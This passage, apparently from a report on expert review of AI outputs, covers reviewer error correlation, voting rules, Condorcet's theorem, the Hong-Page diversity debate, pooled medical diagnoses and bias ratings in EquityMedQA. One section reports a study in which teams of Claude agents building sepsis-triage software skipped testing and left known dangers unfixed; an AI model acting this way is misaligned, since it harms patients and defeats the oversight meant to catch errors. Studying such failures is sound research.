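
Omitted words outnumbered substituted ones by more than two to one. The error rate was 7.2% for the patients' words and 1.9% for the students'. A doctor therefore most needs to check the patient's account, which is also the hardest part to reconstruct from a transcript that reads smoothly. The recordings come from one simulated case, and NotebookLM ran on a mid-2025 model, so current systems may do better. Nolan and Burke also tested transcripts rather than finished notes, and a finished note could drop some of these errors or add new ones.

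A doctor could catch most of the errors by listening to the recording, but that would take as long as the visit. The Romanian users estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day, which is not enough time to listen to two such recordings. Doctors will probably check the note against their memory instead, which works best before the next patient comes in.

California law gives doctors another reason to review AI-written text. Health providers who use AI to write to patients about their clinical information must normally disclose this, but LegalFina's *Section § 1339.75* explains that they don't have to if a human health provider reviews the message first. A careful review helps the patient more than a disclaimer does, but if the provider only glances at the message, the patient loses the warning and gains almost nothing.

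### Who should answer for a missed error

Supporters of mandatory sign-off argue that it protects people by making somebody answerable. A doctor who could lose their licence has a reason to check the AI's output carefully, and a patient knows whom to ask for an explanation. Without a named reviewer, the hospital and the software's developer could blame each other for a mistake.

Critics reply that a signature mainly moves the blame to the person least able to prevent the error. The doctor who signs usually didn't choose the AI system, can't improve its accuracy and doesn't set the number of cases per hour. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the EU law divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems, and doesn't adequately address design and working context as causes. If a system causes harm, it will matter how far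 the overseer followed the instructions that came with it, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. A developer could therefore shift blame to doctors by telling them to verify every line, knowing that few have time to do it.

There is little evidence on whether the threat of liability makes experts check better. In the Romanian survey, 25% of regular users feared legal liability, compared with 50% of everyone else. The fear may keep people from using AI at all, which would not improve checking by those who do use it. Regular users may also stop worrying once they are used to the tool.

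The critics are right about bulk review and rushed work, but their argument is weaker when a doctor had the record, the time to read it and the power to say no, and still didn't read the record. A fair rule would divide liability by who controlled each condition. The hospital or insurer would be liable for an impossible caseload, the developer for limits it failed to disclose, and the doctor for ignoring evidence they had time to read. The Delaware magistrate judge reached a similar result by sparing the local counsel with the last-minute brief.

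Enforcing a rule that requires expert review takes evidence of how the review was done. The EU AI Act will require organisations to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. If those logs record how long each file was open and how often reviewers overruled the system, a court could distinguish a ten-second approval from a five-minute one. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Gull and colleagues did with their engineers, would provide even better evidence.

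## Combining several reviewers: number, independence and voting rules

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses, but how much this helps depends on how often both miss the same ones. Suppose two doctors each miss 20% of the dangerous errors in an AI system's treatment plans. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same errors, perhaps because they learned from the same out-of-date textbook, 20% will still get past both of them.

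Error correlation measures where two reviewers fall between these extremes, from 0 when their mistakes are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. If the correlation were 0.3, both doctors would miss the same 8.8% of the errors, more than twice the share they would both miss if their mistakes were unrelated.

### Why extra reviewers add less and less

The same thing happens when researchers average several experts' ratings of an output. Call the variance of one rater's errors s². If n equally accurate raters have errors with a correlation of r, the variance of their average is:

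s²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

To see why, add up the n ratings. The variance of the total contains s² once for each rater and rs² once for each ordered pair of raters, of which there are n(n − 1). Dividing by n² turns the total into an average and gives the formula. The table shows how much of a single rater's variance remains:

| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
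| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging five raters cuts the variance to 44% of a single rater's, and no number of raters can get it below 30%. Those five are equivalent to about 2.3 independent raters. Two raters with unrelated errors do better than any number of raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, so an organisation may gain more by adding one reviewer who makes different mistakes than by hiring four who make the same ones. People from different professions are obvious candidates, and health equity research has tested this with rater groups.

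Averaging also leaves untouched any bias that all the raters share on every case, such as a habit of overrating long answers.

### One flag, two flags or a majority

Reviewers who pass or fail an output need a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose five independent reviewers each notice a subtle fault 20% of the time and raise a false alarm on 5% of sound outputs. All five will miss the fault with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so at least one will notice it 67% of the time. Similar sums give the other figures:

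| Rule | Faulty outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 20% | 5% |
| At least one of five | 67% | 23% |
| At least two of five | 26% | 2.3% |
| At least three of five (a majority) | 6% | 0.1% |

A majority vote of five catches fewer faults than one reviewer working alone, because it discards the warning of anyone who notices what the others missed. Requiring two flags catches more faults than a single reviewer does and raises fewer than half as many false alarms.

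When the aim is to find rare harm, a flag from one reviewer should usually be enough to prompt a further check. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, this rule will find about 13 of them and raise about 222 false alarms, while a majority rule will find one faulty output and raise one false alarm. Checking the roughly 235 outputs flagged under the one-reviewer rule makes sense if the fault could kill a patient and is easy to confirm once flagged, but less sense if the fault is awkward wording in a letter.

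The one-flag rule is a poor way to score a system, though. In this example, it would put the share of faulty outputs at about 24%, when the true figure is 2%. A majority vote or an average suits a score better because one careless or unusually strict reviewer can't decide the result, but either method works only for faults that most reviewers can recognise. Here, a majority vote would underestimate the share, putting it at about 0.2%.

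NOHARM is stricter still and counts an error as severe only if all three raters agree. This makes the severe errors hard to dispute, but leaves out any that only one specialist knew enough to recognise.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote helps. His jury theorem applies when voters decide independently between two answers, one of which is right. If each voter is right more than half of the time, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

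If each voter is right less than half of the time, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. This applies to the reviewers looking for a subtle fault, who were each right about a faulty output only 20% of the time.

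The theorem depends on the voters' independence as much as on their accuracy. If 101 voters all rely on the same newspaper, their majority vote is no more likely to be right than the newspaper is.

### Do diverse groups beat the ablest?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are interchangeable, so it can't help anyone choose between able reviewers and diverse ones. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a randomly selected team did better than a team of the best individual performers. Page later summed up this result as "diversity trumps ability".

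Their main evidence was a computer simulation of 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random height, where higher points represent better answers. Each simulated problem solver has three step sizes. For example, a solver with steps of 12, 4 and 5 checks the point 12 ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with 4 and 5, and repeats this until none of the three steps leads to a higher point. The next member of the team continues from there.

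In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with teams of nine. On a scale of 1 to 100, random teams reached an average height of 94.8 and teams of the best performers reached 92.5. The random team did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best performers did worse because they resembled one another. In one run, all nine had steps of 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

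Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem, which Page called as true as 1 + 1 = 2. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that no single solver always finds the best answer, but that all the solvers together always do. It also allows unlimited copies of each solver, and extra copies contribute nothing.

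Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers, each assigned a number on a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly turn up all six numbers, so a random team of 50 contains every solver and always finds the best answer. Ten thousand throws will produce far more than 50 copies of the best solver, so a team of the 50 best consists entirely of copies of that solver, which sometimes fails to find the best answer. The random team does better only because the other team is one solver repeated 50 times.

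She also found a gap in the proof. The theorem holds only if no two answers are equally good, a condition Hong and Page had not stated. She rejected Page's advice that an employer choosing 200 people from thousands should bear the theorem in mind and "seek out difference", because no employer can hire copies of an applicant. She also reran the simulation with teams whose members were chosen to be as different as possible. These teams did worse than a typical random team, so she attributed the original result to randomness, not diversity.

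Thompson's critics accept some of her argument. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), finds her discussion of randomness valuable, but calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, and argues that she doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. Grim and colleagues note that an added condition repairs the proof, and that some kinds of diverse team regularly beat random ones. Romaniega, in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), sides with Thompson, lists ten assumptions behind the theorem, and proves a similar one, without the copies, in which ability beats diversity.

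Thompson seems right that the theorem is no guide to hiring, but the simulation's result doesn't depend on the theorem, and other researchers have reproduced it. The simulation may not resemble real expertise, though. Its heights are random, so a solver that does well on one ring of points is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that the best performers might be better described as the luckiest. When they gave neighbouring points similar heights, so that skill could carry over from one problem to another, teams of experts typically beat more diverse ones. Medicine is surely closer to this modified simulation, since a cardiologist who is good at reading one heart trace is usually good at reading the next. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give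 no reliable evidence of when.

The simulation also differs from expert review in that its solvers all agree on which of two answers is better and never replace a good answer with a worse one. Experts often disagree about AI outputs, and the lung pathologists overrode hundreds of right answers. Diversity in the simulation means differences in search method, so the simulation can't show whether programmers from different backgrounds make less correlated errors.

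### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

Evidence from real doctors is more useful here, and it favours larger groups. Much of it comes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students diagnose written cases without seeing one another's answers. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used 1,572 of these cases in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*. They gave a diagnosis one point each time someone listed it first, half a point for second place and a third of a point for third, then ranked the diagnoses by their totals.

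Individuals had a correct diagnosis among their top three 62.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for groups of nine. Groups of two scored 12.5 percentage points higher than individuals, so adding a second person produced more than half of the gain seen with nine. Gains are expected to shrink in this way when people's errors overlap.

Groups might have an unfair advantage because a group can always list three diagnoses, while a doctor might enter only one. To check this, Barnett and colleagues compared only first choices, and groups of nine were still 19.7 points ahead of individuals.

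Pairs of non-specialists also beat single specialists, by 77.7% to 66.3%, on 166 cases in the specialists' own fields. Specialists did barely better than other individuals on these cases, which were written for teaching, but they might have a larger advantage with real patients.

In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) improved on the earlier study's method by using software to match every answer to a standard medical vocabulary. In the earlier study, a person had decided which answers meant the same as the correct diagnosis, but nobody had merged different names for the same wrong one. Votes for a wrong diagnosis could therefore be split between its names, which favoured the correct diagnosis. Across 1,333 cases in the new study, the correct diagnosis was in the top three 46% of the time for individuals and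 76% for groups of ten. The figure for individuals was lower than in the earlier study, perhaps partly because the matching was stricter, but the gain from pooling was at least as large.

Pooling reviewers' decisions helps less when one reviewer is much better than the rest. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that groups reading lower-spine X-rays beat their average member, but beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. A hospital that knows who its best reader is may do better to rely on that person, or at least give their verdict more weight.

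### Mixed groups of doctors and AI models

Adding an AI model to such a group could help if the model makes different mistakes from the doctors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 cases from the same platform, 40,762 diagnoses by physicians, and five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They combined the diagnoses in much the same way, but gave more weight to sources that had done better on a separate set of cases.

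Groups that mixed doctors and LLMs were more accurate than doctors alone or LLMs alone. Adding one of the two best LLMs to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Adding one doctor improved every LLM's results, even though four of the five LLMs outperformed the average doctor.

In their figures, the LLM that missed the fewest diagnoses failed to list the right one in 34% of cases, and individual physicians failed to do so in 49%. If these misses were unrelated, both would have missed the diagnosis in about 17% of cases. The published percentages imply that both missed it in about 24%, an error correlation of roughly 0.3. Some of the overlap must come from cases that are hard for everyone, but when this LLM missed the diagnosis, a physician still listed it 30% of the time.

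A group's accuracy also depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. When a doctor and an LLM were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, whereas two LLMs did so more often. Combining votes from doctors and LLMs therefore favors the right diagnosis, because the wrong votes are spread over several others.

These results seem to conflict with the trials in which doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone. One difference is that the physicians on the platform gave their diagnoses without seeing the LLMs' answers, and a formula then combined the two, so no physician could be misled by a wrong AI answer or reject a correct one. Another difference is that the LLMs were much weaker than current ones. The doctor's contribution was smallest for the best LLM, and it may be even smaller for today's models. Zöller and colleagues also regard the gains they measured as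 an upper limit for clinical practice, because the platform's editors may have left out very common and very rare cases.

They suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which one doctor and a group of LLMs each diagnose the patient, and the hospital calls in a second doctor only if the diagnoses differ or the first doctor is unsure. This could work well because when a doctor and an LLM are both wrong, they usually give different diagnoses, which would bring in the second doctor. It would fail when the LLMs make the same mistake as the first doctor and that doctor is sure of the diagnosis.

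### When every vote is wrong

Developers can also ask one AI model the same question several times and trust the answer if it never changes, but a unanimous answer can still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answer each question in a medical exam benchmark eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, about 59% of the total, and were wrong on 100 of them. On a much harder benchmark, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

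The 100 questions are about 8% of the benchmark. Even if each answer had a 40% chance of being wrong, eight independent answers would all be wrong on fewer than one question in 1,000. But the eight answers come from the same model, with the same gaps in knowledge, so asking again mostly repeats its mistakes. If a hospital sent doctors only the cases on which the model's answers varied, the doctors would never see these errors.

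Wang and colleagues tried to expose false agreement by having the model search for evidence against its own answer and then answer again. The model changed 14–27% of its wrong answers and 3–6% of its right ones, depending on the test. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but the model kept most of its wrong answers. Larger models will be wrong less often, though they could still repeat the mistakes they make.

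Giving copies of a model different roles doesn't make them independent either. *AI Consilium*, a benchmark from October 2026, imitates the meetings at which hospital specialists discuss a difficult patient. Each of eight AI models wrote separate opinions in the roles of different specialists, then combined them into a joint report through rounds of review and revision. The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, with the largest gains in setting priorities, sticking to the facts and coherent reasoning.

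The cause of the improvement is uncertain. A joint report takes much more computing than a single opinion, and a model may improve its work just by trying again. An LLM also did the scoring, although the researchers calibrated it against physicians' ratings. In each case the cardiologist and the oncologist were the same model with different instructions, so they probably shared any false belief about a drug. The choice of model affected the quality of the reports more than the format of the answers did.

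### How discussion and rank undo independence

Most of the gains from pooling came from people who never spoke to one another. Discussion does have an advantage over voting, because if only one of five reviewers notices a subtle fault, that reviewer can show it to the other four. This works well when the fault is easy to demonstrate, such as a dose that exceeds the limit on the drug's label. When the fault is a matter of judgement, the others may talk the lone reviewer out of it. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate. It also cites research showing that group members may leave the work to others or suppress their doubts for the sake of agreement.

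Rank probably makes this worse. If a senior consultant gives an opinion first and two junior doctors go along with it, the three recorded votes reflect only one judgement, and r in the formula rises to 1. A simple precaution is to have everyone write down a verdict before anyone speaks, and to discuss only the cases where they differ. The engineers who checked AI solutions in the EngTrace study also settled their disagreements without seeing who had given which verdict.

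### When everyone is responsible

A group can also fail because each member expects someone else to check. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and John Darley and Bibb Latané made it famous in 1968 with experiments on bystanders in an emergency. It may explain why nobody checked the Mississippi filings, even though two lawyers signed them.

If reviewers check less carefully because others are also checking, most of the benefit of extra reviewers can disappear. Five reviewers who each independently notice a subtle fault 20% of the time will together catch 67% of such faults. If relying on the others lowers each reviewer's rate to 5%, the five will together catch 23%, barely more than one attentive reviewer would catch alone.

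*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) found this problem in AI agents. The researchers had Claude models build software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no software could do both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

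Software built by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than software built by a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five or less for the other two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and to fix a danger when they found one. In a statistical analysis, these differences in testing, finding and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap.

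Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether the agents checked one another's work or a separate agent checked each coder's. Instructions to look for safety problems were also unreliable, as was telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Naming one coder as safety lead worked better, though not equally well for every model. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with safety requirements that the manager wrote down before dividing up the work. The written requirements seem to have helped differently from the safety lead, by making the agents more cautious.

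The study tested AI agents, all of them Claude models, rather than people. The agents may have kept to their own part of the job because their training rewards following instructions closely, while a tired doctor may do so for different reasons. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender, where the gap was smaller. But Srinivasan and colleagues gave the safety lead authority that many human reviewers lack, since it could change any file, including other coders' files.

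## How reviewers' professions and backgrounds change the bias they report

Reviewers who make different mistakes catch more problems together than reviewers who make the same ones, so recruiting from several professions or parts of society seems sensible. Much of the research on whether this works concerns bias, where a reviewer's background seems especially likely to matter.

### Six kinds of bias

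An AI system's answer can be biased even if it is entirely true, and a system that gives every patient the same wrong dose is inaccurate but not biased. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) defined six kinds of bias in medical answers. They consulted physicians and fairness specialists, and studied the failures of Med-PaLM 2, a medical LLM that Google introduced in 2023.

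| Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | An answer about joint health states that young people are not at risk |
| Leaves some groups out | An answer about incontinence covers only women who have given birth |
| Stereotypes | An answer about someone who chose an unmedicated birth uses a stereotypical term for people like her |
| Omits causes outside people's control | An answer mentions that a group tends to get cancer diagnoses late, but not that its members have worse access to care |
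| Accepts a biased premise | An answer about heart disease repeats a derogatory stereotype from the question |
| Could withhold help from some groups | An answer about malaria symptoms gives one group worse information than another |

Only the first kind requires a false statement. In the cancer example, one reviewer might consider the answer complete while another calls it biased, even though both agree on every fact in it.

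### The EquityMedQA study

Pfohl and colleagues built EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers, with 4,619 examples in total. Some questions contain an offensive premise. Others seem harmless, such as one from a person with a low income and no insurance who is coughing up blood and wants lung cancer screening.

In all, 282 people gave 17,099 ratings. They were 11 physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the American public, whom the study calls consumers. The equity experts came from fields such as epidemiology and social work, and five of them also had medical training. The study used three rubrics:

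- Independent: does this answer contain bias, and if so, which kind?
- Pairwise: which of these two answers to the same question is more biased?
- Counterfactual: given two questions that differ only in a detail such as race or location, should the ideal answers differ, do the actual answers differ, and do they show bias?

The counterfactual rubric has reviewers consider the ideal answers because a difference between two answers can be correct. For example, the same fever may suggest one disease in Chad and another in Canada.

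On the independent rubric, the gap between the two expert groups depended on the questions:

| Questions | Physicians reported bias | Equity experts reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed set (140 ordinary, 100 provocative) | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| EquityMedQA | 14.1% | 12.6% |

On two sets, ordinary health searches and provocative questions that Med-PaLM 2 had written, physicians reported more bias than the equity experts did.

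The inconsistency may be partly due to how few people produced each percentage. One equity expert rated 39 items in the whole study and another rated 2,783, so a single strict or lenient rater could shift the group's figure. The published confidence intervals don't account for this because they were calculated as if every rating were independent.

Consumers rated only the mixed set, and reported the most bias:

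| | Physicians | Equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that reported bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| Answers that most raters called biased | 2% | 8% | 21% |

Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 or over. Black participants reported it in 59% of ratings and White participants in 37%. This gap narrowed after adjustment for age and sex but remained statistically significant. Men and women did not differ significantly (44% and 41%).

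The oldest consumers reported bias about as often as the equity experts. Pfohl and colleagues had no demographic data on either expert group, so age or background could explain some of the difference between the professions.

The other two rubrics give better evidence that profession matters. When physicians compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to ordinary questions with those of its predecessor, Med-PaLM, they saw a difference in bias in only 4% of pairs. The equity experts judged Med-PaLM 2 less biased in 19.3% of pairs and more biased in 2.0%. Random choices would have split about evenly, so the equity experts were responding to something in the answers, though it may not always have been bias. Their most common reason for preferring Med-PaLM 2 was that it included more groups, which an answer could do simply by being longer.

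Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of the handwritten counterfactual pairs and equity experts in 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians agreed with one another somewhat on whether the ideal answers should differ (an alpha of 0.28), while equity experts agreed no more than chance would predict. On whether the answers showed bias, agreement was no better than chance among physicians and perhaps slightly better among equity experts (0.11). These results hint that it could be useful to have physicians judge the medicine and equity experts judge the bias, but agreement was low throughout and the comparison covered only 102 pairs.

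### A false claim that eight of ten experts missed

Pfohl and colleagues also used nine questions from an earlier study of false beliefs about race in medicine. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer. One of Med-PaLM 2's answers included the misconception that Black skin "tends to be thicker than white skin", but only one physician and one equity expert reported bias in it.

Two of the five equity experts judged this answer less biased than Med-PaLM's, which correctly said that skin thickness is unrelated to colour. Most raters also passed answers that recommended kidney-function formulas that adjust for race, although newer recommended formulas do not.

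The five additional readers, all equity experts, noticed the false claim about skin no more often than the physicians did. Recognising the error requires some knowledge of skin. The physicians worked in family, general, internal and emergency medicine, and the equity experts' listed fields did not include dermatology either. Both groups also worked quickly, taking a median of just over a minute per item, so some raters may have known the fact but missed the mistake because they were skimming.

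### Why more reports may not mean better detection

The study had no reference standard for bias, so nobody can tell which reports were right. The results from the mixed set therefore don't show that consumers are the best at finding bias or that physicians are the worst.

Suppose three panels review 100 answers, ten of which are biased, and report bias at the same rates as the physicians, equity experts and consumers. The first panel flags eight answers, all correctly. The second flags 22, nine correctly and 13 wrongly. The third flags 43 at random and catches about four of the ten biased answers, fewer than either of the other panels.

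The consumers in the study agreed with one another only slightly more than a random panel would. By a rough calculation from the published agreement figures, a consumer had a 43% chance of flagging an answer, which rose to 44% if another consumer had flagged it. For equity experts the chance rose from 22% to 31%, and for physicians from 8% to 16%. Whether a consumer reported bias therefore depended far more on the consumer than on the answer. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may have reported bias out of caution when a question needed expertise they lacked. A report from only one reviewer can still be right, since that person may recognise a slight that nobody else has experienced, but it needs a reason that others can examine.

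Researchers who quote a reported rate can easily present it as fact. *FairMedQA* (2025) cites the study for the statement that 12.6% of LLM responses "are found to be biased". That figure is the share of one model's answers that one group of experts judged biased, on questions chosen to provoke bias. The same group reported bias in only 3.0% of answers to ordinary health searches.

People outside a group can also see more harm than its members do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how members and non-members of various groups rated the toxicity of content about those groups. Non-members gave lower ratings than members to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. If members' ratings are the standard, non-members underestimated the harm in content about Asian people and overestimated it for the other three groups.

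Researchers can measure some kinds of bias without asking anyone to judge the answers, by changing a patient's race or income, keeping the symptoms the same, and counting how often the AI system's recommendation changes. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes an earlier audit of this kind, which tested nine LLMs on 32 variants of each of 1,000 emergency cases. The audit found differences by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity that had no medical justification. Someone still has to decide which differences are justified, and the method would miss the skin claim if the system made it in every case.

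### Which traits make a difference?

Other studies point to traits other than age, so the age gap among the consumers may not mean that every panel needs young people. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity to rate the harm in 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. When a woman and a man rated the same image, the woman had a 55% chance of giving the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance was 57% for Black raters compared with White raters, and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

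These differences between individuals are small, but they changed the verdict on some images. In simulations that drew five ratings at a time for each of 450 bias-related images, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else passed. Panels of white raters passed 17 that the others flagged.

Rastogi and colleagues also report that raters trained in safety policy missed much of the bias that the larger panel saw, but the way the images were chosen makes this comparison unfair to the trained raters. The researchers wanted images that people would disagree about, so they favoured ones that had split the trained raters, especially ones that most of those raters had passed. The larger panel was therefore bound to find harm that the trained raters had missed. The researchers also had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they couldn't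 separate the effect of training from that of background.

Sex and ethnicity mattered for the images and age hardly did, while age mattered most for the medical answers and sex did not. The rest of the evidence is just as inconsistent:

- *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which asked people which models they preferred, reports that a model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.
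- *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) identifies raters' ethnicity and gender as consistent causes of polarised ratings of toxicity and hate speech.
- Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system. Race, income and sexual orientation did not predict people's ratings on their own.

PluriHarms used requests chosen to divide opinion, yet the raters' traits, including psychological measures, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27.3%.

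Demographic traits may partly be proxies for experience. In the PluriHarms study, people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings. *Just a strange pic* (2025) suggests that women and non-White raters gave images higher harm scores because the harmful categories more often depicted people like them. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only rater traits that predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of the data were attitudes to the particular post, such as whether a site should remove it. This result is nearly circular, since anyone who wants a post removed will probably call it toxic.

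Professional training doesn't give reviewers a common standard either. Jafari and colleagues studied three psychiatrists, who disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a shared standard would matter most, and least about responses on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). But in HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of physician explained very little of the variation in verdicts. How much a panel's make-up matters can therefore depend on the kind of output it reviews.

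### A ranking that survived losing half its experts

In one large study, the choice of experts had almost no effect on the result. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer science researchers made over 6,000 comparisons of research proposals by 24 AI systems, without knowing which system had written each proposal. When two researchers judged the same pair, they agreed on which proposal was better overall only 56.8% of the time.

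The ranking was nevertheless very stable. Chen and colleagues recalculated it 200 times with a random half of the experts, and the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.980 with the full one, where 1 means an identical order. When they left out one field of computer science at a time, the correlation averaged 0.998. In small pilots with four biologists and four physicists, the four systems tested ranked in the same order as in the main ranking.

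Individual preferences largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, and the systems were far apart in quality. The ratings imply that the best system would beat the worst about 97% of the time, so almost any competent panel would have ranked those two the same way. Removing a field also changed the panel less than it might seem, because most of the experts had several fields in common. Of the 105 experts, 89 listed expertise in natural language processing and 85 in machine learning.

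A stable ranking can still reflect a preference that all the experts share. When two systems were about equally strong, the experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time. After adjusting for length, the ranking correlated at only 0.84 with the original. The adjustment therefore changed the order much more than losing half the experts did, and reshuffling the panel would not have revealed the effect of length.

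The result also doesn't apply to finding rare faults. A medical panel that loses half its members at random may rank AI systems almost the same as before, but it may miss a false claim about skin if its only dermatologist is among those who leave.

### Choosing a panel

To catch some faults, a panel needs a reviewer who knows a particular fact. One EquityMedQA question describes a Black patient in intensive care who is increasingly short of breath, although the monitor keeps showing an oxygen level of 98%. A good answer should mention that these monitors can read too high on darker skin. A physician of any ethnicity who knows this can notice when an answer leaves it out, but a reviewer who doesn't know it will probably miss the omission, even if they are Black.

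Other faults are easier to recognise for the people they affect. Someone who has tried to get lung cancer screening without insurance may notice that an answer recommends a programme they could never have used. Some answers need both kinds of reviewer. If an answer explains why a group tends to be diagnosed with cancer late, an epidemiologist can check the causes it gives, and members of the group can judge whether it seems to blame them.

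Where possible, it is better to recruit reviewers for relevant experience than for a demographic trait that might go with it. A panel for questions about care without insurance should include uninsured people, whatever their ethnicity. Demographic quotas make more sense for a general-purpose system, because nobody can list in advance every experience that will matter, and a broad mix of people is a rough way to cover many of them. But a quota can leave a group with very few reviewers. The EquityMedQA consumer panel, which matched targets for the American population by age and ethnicity, had only 12 Asian members.

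An organisation also needs to follow up reports made by only one reviewer, however it chooses its panel. The skin claim would have passed a majority vote in both expert groups, but a dermatologist who saw either flag could have settled the question in a minute.

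## Whether a more diverse workforce builds less biased AI

Reviewers can judge an AI system's answers only after someone has built it, but many people hope to prevent bias earlier by hiring a more diverse group of builders. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a report for the AI Now Institute, made an influential case for this. It called biased AI systems and the lack of diversity among their builders "two versions of the same problem".

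### What the AI Now report showed

West and colleagues reported that, around 2018, women made up 18% of authors at leading AI conferences, 15% of Facebook's AI research staff and 10% of Google's AI research staff. Only 2.5% of Google's workforce was Black.

They also collected examples of biased systems. An experimental Amazon tool for ranking job applicants learned from the company's past hiring and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Engineers changed the tool to treat such words as neutral, but Amazon couldn't be sure this had removed the bias and eventually abandoned it. In a 2018 test of three commercial systems that classify faces by gender, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women and the lowest for lighter-skinned men.

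From this, West and colleagues inferred a "feedback loop" between discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory tools. The idea is plausible, but they based it on a review of existing research and did not compare systems built by more and less diverse teams. Data alone could explain several of their examples. Amazon's tool copied past hiring decisions, and would probably have done so even if women had programmed it. Only 7% of the faces in a popular set of over 15,000 face photographs were Black, because its makers used news pictures from the early 2000s, which mostly showed white men.

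Supporters could reply that a more diverse team would have noticed these problems sooner. That may be true, but it is a different claim from saying that women write less biased code, and each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People from under-represented groups individually produce or tolerate less bias | Many programmers do the same task alone, and those from under-represented groups build less biased systems |
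| People from different groups make different mistakes, so mixed teams can cancel some of them out | Errors are more alike within groups than between them, and combining work across groups reduces bias |
| Mixed teams choose different problems and requirements | Teams with the freedom to choose make different choices, and their finished systems treat people more fairly |

### An experiment with 400 programmers

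The best test of individual programmers is *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020). About 400 programmers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The programmers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions.

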